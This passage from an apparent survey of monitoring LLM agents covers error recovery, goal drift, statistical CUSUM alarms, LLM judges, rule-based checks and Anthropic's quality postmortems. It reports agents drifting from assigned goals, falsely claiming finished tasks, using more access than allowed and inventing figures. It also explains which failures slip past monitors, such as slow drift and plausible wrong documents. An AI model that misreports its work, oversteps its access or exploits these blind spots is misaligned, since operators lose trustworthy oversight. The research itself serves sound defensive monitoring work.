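Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in which human annotators marked the first mistake. The runs covered programming, command-line and bioinformatics tasks. In the programming runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The rates in the command-line runs were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap may arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Even at the rates seen after a wrong step, a streak of wrong steps would last only about two steps on average. As in the kettle run, agents soon go back to sensible steps, but the consequences of the mistake remain. In 84.1% of failed programming and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

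Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% for programming and 19% for command-line work. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error that the agent has overlooked. They call the recovery results "directional" because they come from smaller samples.

Agents do better on a different measure of recovery. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. They fixed 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, later corrected only 18.74% of its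 faulty steps, as judged by another language model.

These figures don't contradict the 30.5%, because Duan and colleagues count an error as fixed once that problem is gone, even if the agent doesn't finish the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error. They did no better when they fixed only some errors (18.0%) than when they fixed none (20.6%). Mittal's claim that agents rarely recover therefore holds for some models and tasks, but not all.

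### Agents that leave their assigned goal

An agent can also stop pursuing the goal in its instructions while still carrying out each step competently. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed four models either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured the other goal without directly ordering a change.

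The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, agents given a plain instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those given one to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling an agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case.

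Arike and colleagues suspected that agents copy patterns from earlier in the run. In a further test, they replaced the agents' earlier messages with nonsense, and drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. Filler text of the same length had much less effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift over the next ten steps. Across the fund simulation tests that used inherited runs, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In one of these tests, several models bought the right stocks with new money but did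 not sell the wrong ones already in the portfolio.

Goal drift is different from accumulated error. An agent that buys the wrong kind of stock has drifted from its goal even if its arithmetic is perfect, whereas the kettle agent pursues its goal throughout and still orders the wrong quantity. The two problems may share a cause, since what came earlier changed what the model did next in both the inherited runs and the artificial histories. But runs that put agents under heavy pressure or give them many mistakes they didn't make can't show how often agents drift in ordinary use.

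### Checking each step

Mittal recommends checking steps during the run wherever a reliable reference or a cheap consistency test exists. In a simple model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a sound run picks up an error with probability q at each step. A run with an error then recovers with probability r or fails with probability b at each later step. If q is 1%, b is 10% and the agent never recovers, about 41% of runs have not failed by step 100. If checks raise r to 40%, that figure rises to about 82%, even though sound runs still pick up errors at the same rate. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why catching errors can be as useful as preventing them.

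The difficulty is finding something to check against. Mittal's simulator has the right answer to every step, but an operator who had those answers wouldn't need the agent. Some partial tests are easy. A parser can reject a malformed action, and a program can confirm that accounts balance. Comparing the year in the file with the year in the request would have stopped the kettle run at step 1, if somebody had thought to write that test. Programmers often have tests already. But no test can tell whether an agent has picked the right explanation for a fault, so an operator has to rely on a language model's judgement or on statistical signs that the run is unusual.

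Step checks can also interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system identified 64% of the errors the agent left unfixed, and 72% of its warnings were right. The researchers tested only the predictions, so it isn't known whether acting on them would improve results.

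### Finding the first wrong step

Developers need runs with the errors marked to train a step check or measure its error rates. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) labelled 184 failures in multi-agent systems with the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. The annotators worked from logs, so they had to judge whether a correct action would have changed the outcome.

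Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. In the shorter runs, GPT-4o found the right step less often than random guessing would have when it was shown the whole log at once. The study's judges are now old, but better models don't remove the doubt about the labels. *DoVer* (2025) identified 14 cases with uncertain labels, and on these GPT-4o matched the label 24% of the time and GPT-5 only 7%. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, and a mismatch could mean that the label was wrong.

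Rahman and colleagues tested newer judges on longer runs by single agents. The best judge found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed programming runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it about half the time. Human annotators agreed fairly well on the step (kappa 0.73). But in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up through several weak decisions, so there was no single turning point and no clear first mistake.

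Judging only whether a run failed was easier, though still unreliable. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed programming runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failures.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. Using Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. They suggest using such a model to stop an agent at its first mistake, but this test used Scout only on finished runs.

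## A statistical alarm trained on normal runs

To train Scout, Rahman and colleagues needed a large collection of runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Few operators have such labels, but most have plenty of runs that went well. A statistical alarm instead uses those successful runs to build a model of normal behavior, and it signals when a new run departs from that model.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built an alarm of this kind and tested it mainly on agents that run on small language models. The preprint, published in August, has a single author, who also created most of the failures in the tests. But Dubey is candid about where the alarm fails, and most of those weaknesses would affect any similar alarm.

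### Predicting the next step

After each step, Dubey's software turns the telemetry into a list of 43 numbers. Thirty-two of them summarise the text of the step, including what the tool returned. The software sorts every three-character sequence in the text into a fixed set of bins, so similar texts produce similar numbers without the use of a language model. Four numbers describe how much probability the agent's model assigned to the words it produced. The other seven record the kind of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

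Later versions add 17 numbers, such as whether the agent is repeating a call and how well a tool's result matches the query. Leaving out the four word probabilities had no effect on the alarm's accuracy in the four datasets that included them, which is useful because some model suppliers withhold these probabilities.

None of these numbers shows whether the agent is right. An error followed by a repeated call can be part of a perfectly good run. The alarm therefore checks whether each step is what one would expect after the steps before it. Dubey's main version predicts the next step with an echo-state network, a neural network that carries a memory of earlier steps. If x_t is the list of numbers for step t and h_t is the memory, then

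h_t = (1 − α) × h_(t−1) + α × tanh(W h_(t−1) + V x_t)

predicted x_(t+1) = A × [h_t, x_t, 1]

The first line mixes the old memory with the new step, and α sets how quickly old steps fade. The matrices W and V are random and stay fixed, so only A is learned from data. The software chooses A to make predictions on healthy runs as close as possible to what happened next. This is a form of regression with a direct solution, so fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a more conventional network that Dubey also tried.

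When the next step arrives, the software compares it with the prediction. It divides the error in each number by the usual error on healthy runs and squares the result. If the length of an agent's output usually differs from the prediction by 100 characters, an output that differs by 300 scores 3² = 9. The largest score is the surprise for that step, and z_t measures how far the surprise is above its average in healthy runs, in units of its normal spread.

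### Adding up small surprises

A single surprising step is weak evidence, because healthy runs contain some too. A long series of mildly surprising steps is much stronger evidence, even if none of them stands out. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting industrial production, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the software subtracts an allowance, k, at every step. In a healthy run, z averages about zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. The "max" stops the sum from falling below zero. Otherwise, a long normal stretch could push it so low that a later problem would go unnoticed.

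Take k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, with z = 1 at every step. The sum rises by 0.5 each time. It reaches 4 at step 8 and passes it at step 9, when the alarm sounds. No single step looks extreme. If healthy values followed a bell curve, about one step in six would score 1 or more, and a rule that flagged only steps above 3 would never react. The time to an alarm depends strongly on the size of the surprise:

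| z at every step | Alarm at step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 41 |
| 0.5 or less | never |

Dubey's software keeps separate sums for the text, the word probabilities and the action data, and compares the largest with the threshold. A change in only a few of the 43 numbers would hardly show in a single average over all of them. In Dubey's simulations, using separate sums mattered more than the choice of network.

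To set the threshold, the software processes healthy runs that it did not use for fitting and records the highest sum in each. It then picks the value that only 5% of those runs exceed. This limit applies to runs, so it is much stricter than a limit of 5% of steps.

### Which failures it detects

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three small open models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B) and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, all four well behind current models. The preprint is inconsistent about how many runs used real tools. The number is 770 according to the introduction and all of them according to a later passage, but the list of limitations mentions mock tools.

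In most of the failed runs, Dubey's software caused the failure at a known step, for example by giving the agent a damaged tool result. The share that the alarm detected varied widely between types of failure and between the nine datasets in this comparison:

| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
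| An abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| A garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
| The wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The alarm works well when a failure changes what the agent does. An agent that receives the wrong document usually keeps working normally, so its telemetry looks healthy, as with the kettle agent that opened the sales file for the wrong year. The alarm showed the same pattern on ATBench, another group's collection of agent runs, where it detected 51% of runs in which the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

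Adding measures that compare a tool's result with the query raised the detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% across ten datasets. Detection rose only to 45% when the old and new measures shared one false-alarm allowance. The new measures still can't detect a wrong number in the right format, because a file that lists 40 kettles looks as plausible as one that lists 240.

Every version of the alarm that relies on single-step surprise also missed slow changes of goal, even though a cumulative sum is designed to catch small, persistent changes. The network predicts each step from the ones before it. When an agent drifts slowly, those earlier steps have already drifted too, so the prediction shifts with them and z never rises above the allowance.

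In the abstract listed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that the alarm detects 71% of failures and attributes that figure to the 2,823 runs. According to the body of the preprint, the figure comes from a simulation in which software wrote the telemetry directly and no agent ran. Dubey states that no claim about deployment is based on it. The ranges in the table are therefore a better guide than the 71%.

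Failures that arise on their own are even harder for the alarm to detect. In 30 runs without an injected fault, agents failed 11 times. In seven of these failures, the agent stopped without answering. A five-line program caught all seven by checking whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call. Three more contained invented counts, and the alarm caught one of them. Overall, the alarm's scores were no higher for failed runs than for healthy ones. Eleven failures are too few to give a reliable rate, but nothing in them suggests that the alarm's success with injected faults carries over to natural ones.

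Dubey's software is fast enough for real-time use. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step and a median of 0.67 to prepare the step's telemetry. The total is under a millisecond, less than a hundredth of the time the fastest of Beno's models needed to judge an action. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), another neural-network detector, takes 32 milliseconds per check, which is still 17 to 27 times faster than the language-model judges it was compared with. However, Dubey's software can't stop a step from happening, because it needs the tool's result before it can score the step.

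### Failures that end too soon

A cumulative sum takes time to reach its threshold. With the allowance and threshold from the example, a nine-step failure triggers an alarm if z averages more than 0.94, but a three-step failure does so only if the average is above 1.83. Lowering the threshold would catch more short failures but also flag more healthy runs.

How much this matters depends on how long agents keep going after a mistake. Dubey tested the alarm on AFTraj-2K, a dataset from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) in which teams of agents solve mathematics, programming and research tasks. Of the 1,882 runs with at least four steps, 771 failed. The alarm's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.745. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a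 perfect alarm would give 1, so the scores do help distinguish failed runs from healthy ones.

Yet at the 5% false-alarm setting, the alarm detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as it would have caught by flagging 5% of runs at random. AUROC measures how well the scores rank all runs, but an operator has to choose one threshold, and here almost no failed runs scored high enough to cross it.

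The main reason is that 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the decisive mistake, and the alarm detected none of those. Only 53 failures, or 6.9%, continued for nine steps or more. The alarm caught about 27 of these (51%), which is most of the roughly 37 failures it caught in total. A simpler detector, which measures how far each step lies from normal and has no memory, caught 17% of these longer failures.

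These lengths depend on where the dataset marks the mistake. Zhang and colleagues produced some of the failures by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue, so the step is known. For runs that failed naturally, language models proposed the decisive step and others voted on it, and such judgements are often wrong. Marking the mistake a few steps off could move many runs into or out of the three-step group, but it would be unlikely to make short failures look long.

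Larger agents have the same problem. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 to an agent that operates desktop programs and completes 80% of its 361 test tasks. The alarm combines six signals, including how much the agent writes, how unusual the next screen is and how often its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". It detected 42.3% of the failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, which was early enough for someone to step in. It also flagged 6.6% of the successful runs.

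The alarm detected 61% of failures in tasks that involve several programs, where the agent tends to struggle for a long time. It detected none of the failures in tasks with a media player or a text document, but there were only five. In the failures it missed, the agent typically took a few normal-looking actions, got the task wrong and reported that it had finished.

Much of the alarm's success comes from failed runs being longer. A counter that raises an alarm at step 40 would have detected 34% of the failures and flagged 6.9% of the successes. On runs that Kumar and colleagues had held out, CURA detected 41% of the failures and flagged 5.6% of the successes, so the six signals add something, but much less than the 42.3% might suggest.

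In this test, a fifth of the runs failed, and about 61% of CURA's alarms were real. If one run in 50 failed and CURA's error rates stayed the same, only 12% of its alarms would be real.

### When the agent changes

A description of normal runs applies to one agent in one setting. Dubey fitted the alarm to runs by Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. The alarm flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, little better than guessing. After Dubey refitted it to healthy runs by Llama, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The alarm had therefore failed because its description of normal runs did not fit Llama, not because Llama's failures were hard to detect.

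Smaller changes may matter too. Dubey warns that the healthy runs must come from the exact conditions of live use, including the same tools, typical delays and temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is). When Kumar and colleagues replaced only the model that plans the task, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. Its scores still ranked runs moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.717, so this change affected the threshold more than the ranking.

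Dubey's result on AFTraj-2K is hard to reconcile with this. The preprint describes the ranking as transferring to that dataset without retraining, although its agents and tasks differ far more from Dubey's own than Llama's runs did from Qwen's. The preprint doesn't explain why the ranking survived the larger change but collapsed after the smaller one. Until someone does, an operator would be unwise to rely on either the ranking or the threshold after changing models.

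Refitting takes seconds, but collecting the runs can take much longer. Dubey's software needs at least 15 healthy runs. If none of 15 triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 healthy runs without a false alarm. Showing that it is below 1% takes at least 299. An agent that handles thousands of tasks a day produces that many runs within hours. One that handles ten a day needs six days to produce 59, so if its operator updates the agent every week, the alarm has a trustworthy threshold for about one day in seven.

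Training on normal runs doesn't require examples of failure, but someone still has to confirm which runs succeeded. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the agent claimed success in 331 runs, and 64 of those had failed. An operator who accepted the claims would have trained the alarm on a set in which almost a fifth of the runs were failures, most of them the quiet kind that the alarm already misses.

Silent updates by a model's supplier are worse, because the operator doesn't know that the alarm needs refitting. A sudden rise in alerts may show that something has changed, but refitting the alarm to the new runs defines the new behaviour as normal, whether or not it is good.

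### A language model as the judge

A language model can judge the run instead, which requires neither a refit nor a stock of healthy runs. Dubey at first assumed a judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of healthy cases. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 161 labelled prompts, it detected only 54.8% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases (2% to 13%).

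The judge and the alarm made different mistakes. The judge recognised all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. The alarm caught every case of corrupted content on the same dataset, but its results vary: elsewhere it did poorly with garbled results and wrong documents.

This suggests using the alarm to trigger calls to the judge. In simulation, with assumed error rates for the judge, this kept 82% of the detections that a judge at every step would have made, with 8% of the calls. With measured error rates, the same design still saved calls but kept only 43% of the detections, because the earlier result depended on error rates that the real judge didn't have.

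Calling a judge at every step also gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues had several models judge AFTraj-2K runs one step at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general model tested, raised at least one alarm in 43.2% of healthy runs.

Training can reduce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labelled runs, and it flagged only 2.4% of the healthy runs while locating 59.5% of the decisive errors at the exact step. But the test runs came from the same pipeline as the training runs. On an outside dataset, the model located 57.7% of the errors correctly, but that dataset contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure how often the model would raise false alarms on unfamiliar work.

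### Recomputing the answer

For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the result. Suppose an agent looks up the prices of three kettles at £40 each and a toaster at £25, and reports a total of £155. A program can add up the prices in the tool results, get £145 and reject the answer. Dubey wrote a check like this and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check needs a threshold or a description of normal runs.

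Dubey compared these checks with the alarm on the same runs:

| | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical alarm | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

With 63 healthy runs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. Dubey also wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which makes the comparison unfair to the alarm. But on 120 later runs with new tasks, the checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Without any changes, they also caught all 110 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, though that test included only ten healthy runs, so it shows little about false alarms.

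Another check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step. Unlike the recomputed total, it can run before the agent answers.

These checks are precise, but they apply only where someone can state in advance what must add up and which calls are necessary. Like the temporal rules, they have to come from a person who knows the task. They also don't test the tool results themselves. The kettle agent subtracted 10 from 40 and ordered 30, which matches the file it had opened. An arithmetic check would approve the order even though the agent had opened the wrong file.

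### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey also tested whether a detected failure can be repaired. When the checks flagged a run, the software returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue from there with one of several hints. Each figure below is an average of three attempts at 55 wrong runs:

| Hint after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
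| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check the work again | 36% |
| The failed check and the recomputed values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

The plain retry in the first row is the baseline, because a language model that tries again will sometimes succeed by luck. Only the 45% result is clearly better than that baseline after correcting for the number of hints tested. Giving the agent the recomputed values did not help more than naming the check, even though nearly half of the hints with recomputed values contained the correct total. The gap between 45% and 36% may be due to chance, since Dubey compared each hint only with the plain retry.

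The best hint raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. Retrying without a hint would have produced about 7 of those 21 percentage points. The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so none got worse.

An alarm with false positives can't guarantee that. Kumar and colleagues used their alarm to call in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent during the run. They reran 70 failed tasks with this setup. The alarm went off in 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that the alarm, at this more sensitive setting, had wrongly flagged, and eight of those failed. The stronger model never intervened in two of the eight, so some of the losses come from ordinary variation between runs, and some of the gains must too.

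Repair also depends on the cause. In 25 further runs with injected faults, Dubey found that retrying fixed four of the five changes of goal and none of the other faults. If a tool is broken, retrying gives the same broken result, and an alarm can at most end the run early. The alarm stopped looping agents after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Is the alarm better than chance?

Some monitors respond to a suspicious run by withholding the answer. This always reduces the number of wrong answers, because a withheld answer isn't counted as wrong. If an agent answers 56% of questions wrongly and a monitor withholds a third of its answers at random, the share of questions with a wrong answer falls to 37%, even though the monitor has done nothing to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

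In the preprint *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) compared a monitor of this kind with random withholding at the same rate. The monitor withholds an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini on 600 tasks, it withheld 33.5% of answers, and wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks, a drop of 23 points. Random withholding would have reduced them to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

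When the monitor reacted to tool errors, 85% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. When it reacted to unexplained numbers, only 24% would have been, which is far worse than picking at random. This was partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as unexplained numbers. Dubey tested a narrower version of this rule that checks only amounts of money and accepts any that can be calculated from the tool results. It flagged none of 25 healthy runs.

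Even the 4 points may not be real, because the scoring method is crude. It accepts an answer that shares a few words with a reference text, and most of the reference texts only describe the task. Gurram later wrote a stricter program that checks the calls an agent made and the values it reported. By that standard, 100 of the 186 answers the monitor withheld would have been wrong, whereas random withholding would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because two identical runs of GPT-4o mini disagree on about 15% of tasks. Gurram has withdrawn the earlier claim that the monitor reduces false answers on every model that calls tools.

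CURA passes the same kind of test. Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs by risk, and the riskiest fifth contained 52% of the failures, compared with 20% expected in a random fifth. But the number of words the agent had written separated failures from successes almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with CURA's 0.83.

Gurram also tested the monitor on a mistake that leaves no visible trace. Just before an agent's first tool call ran, the software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as another city or another patient's number. In pairs of runs that differed only in this replacement, the error rate was 52.4% without it and 74.5% with it. The tool-error rule flagged 3.2% of the runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of those without one.

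## Anthropic's 2025 quality faults, a change between runs that tests missed

A failure that can't be detected in a single run can still show up across thousands of runs as a lower success rate. In August and early September 2025, some users got worse answers from Claude than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the servers and software that run the models. The faults affected Claude Code, so some of its users experienced between-run drift.

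### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | not published | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | not published | 4 to 12 September |

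The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go to the same one. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two customers using the same model could therefore have had very different experiences.

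The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program.

The remaining fault affected how Claude chooses each token. Claude calculates probabilities for the candidates and draws one at random from the most likely. On TPUs, several chips share this calculation. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and its engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to steps that ran at different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The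 shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's load-balancing change because such changes are routine. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported no ongoing issues on 12 September, although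 the fix didn't reach every platform until the 18th.

Anthropic tests new versions on benchmarks, checks some outputs by hand and releases first to small "canary" groups, so that a fault reaches few people before someone notices it. All three faults got past these checks. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still end well after one bad answer. A small canary group may also never produce the combination of batch size and configuration that triggers an intermittent error.

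The faults also made one another harder to detect. Each produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports looked like random deterioration with no single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules made diagnosis harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing on those systems is especially important for the routing fault, because a test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal that customers' requests are going elsewhere. The company also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Like the recomputed totals in Dubey's experiments, this test should detect only one kind of error, but do so precisely.

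### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code got worse again the following spring. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, Anthropic attributed this to three changes to the product. The API, through which other software uses the models, worked normally.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The tests had detected the decline, but Anthropic had misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, which no drift detector could have determined.

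The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It arose only in sessions that had been idle, two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster than expected, so a chart of tokens per session might have hinted at the problem earlier than any quality test.

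On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

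The 2026 faults closely resembled those of 2025. The changes affected different users on different schedules, together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic again had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary variation. But the 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 faults were in the software around the model, so a monitor that queried the API directly might have detected the earlier faults but could not have detected the later ones.

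Users noticed the problem first both times. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, claims that this generally happens when operators cut costs, but offers no data. The two postmortems are consistent with the claim but don't prove it, because companies seldom publish postmortems about faults their tests caught before release. Complaints can also rise when nothing has changed. One explanation for the belief in 2023 that GPT-4 had deteriorated was that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more.

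### Repeating a fixed set of tasks

An operator who doesn't want to wait for complaints can give the agent the same tasks at intervals and compare the scores. An early and much-cited use of this method is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's results on three of their tasks changed sharply:

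| Task | Questions | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 500 | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Answer a sensitive question directly | 100 | 21% | 5% |

On the prime numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy instead rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the study as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites,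 both would have scored about 50%. Both versions usually skipped the divisions needed to find the answer, even when they listed them.

The code result has a similar explanation. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when submitted unedited. Chen and colleagues counted these programs as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticized.

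The objection refutes the claim that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the change could still do harm, because software built around the March version's habits could break in June even if the model was as capable as before. For operators, the 2023 dispute mainly shows why the choice of fixed tasks matters. If the shop tested its agent only on customers who deserved a refund, an agent that had begun to refund everybody would get a perfect score.

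Testing more often helps to date a change. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated standard tests on ChatGPT every month and found noticeable changes between March and April and between June and July. On an emotion-recognition test, for example, ChatGPT's score rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, but was back at 25.1% in September. Comparing only June with September would have missed both the rise and the fall.

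*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) turns the method into a routine for companies that depend on another company's model. The company lists the failures it can't accept, sorts its test tasks by risk, and runs each task several times whenever the model changes. If the results for any category cross its limit, the company has to adapt the prompts, revise the workflow or fall back on another model. This works when the supplier announces updates, but to catch unannounced ones, the company has to run the tests on a schedule and pay for them even when the model hasn't changed.

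Even a well-chosen test set measures only what its scoring covers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks with automatic tests. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests. A model update that made code harder to maintain but no less likely to pass would not lower the scores. Test sets also leak into the training data for new models, which can raise scores without improving the work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended abandoning the set partly for this reason.

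### Comparing distributions

Live runs contain tasks that no fixed test set includes. Even without labels, an operator can compare how often the agent called each tool this week and last week. The operator can also convert the agent's messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and check whether their distribution has changed.

Suppose the kettle manufacturer recalls a product. Last week the shop's agent issued refunds in 260 of 1,000 runs, and this week in 520 of 1,000. The chi-squared test, the usual test for such counts, gives 142, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The alarm is almost certainly not due to chance, but as with the bad batch of kettles, only the requests have changed. The embeddings would shift too, since half the messages are now about the recall.

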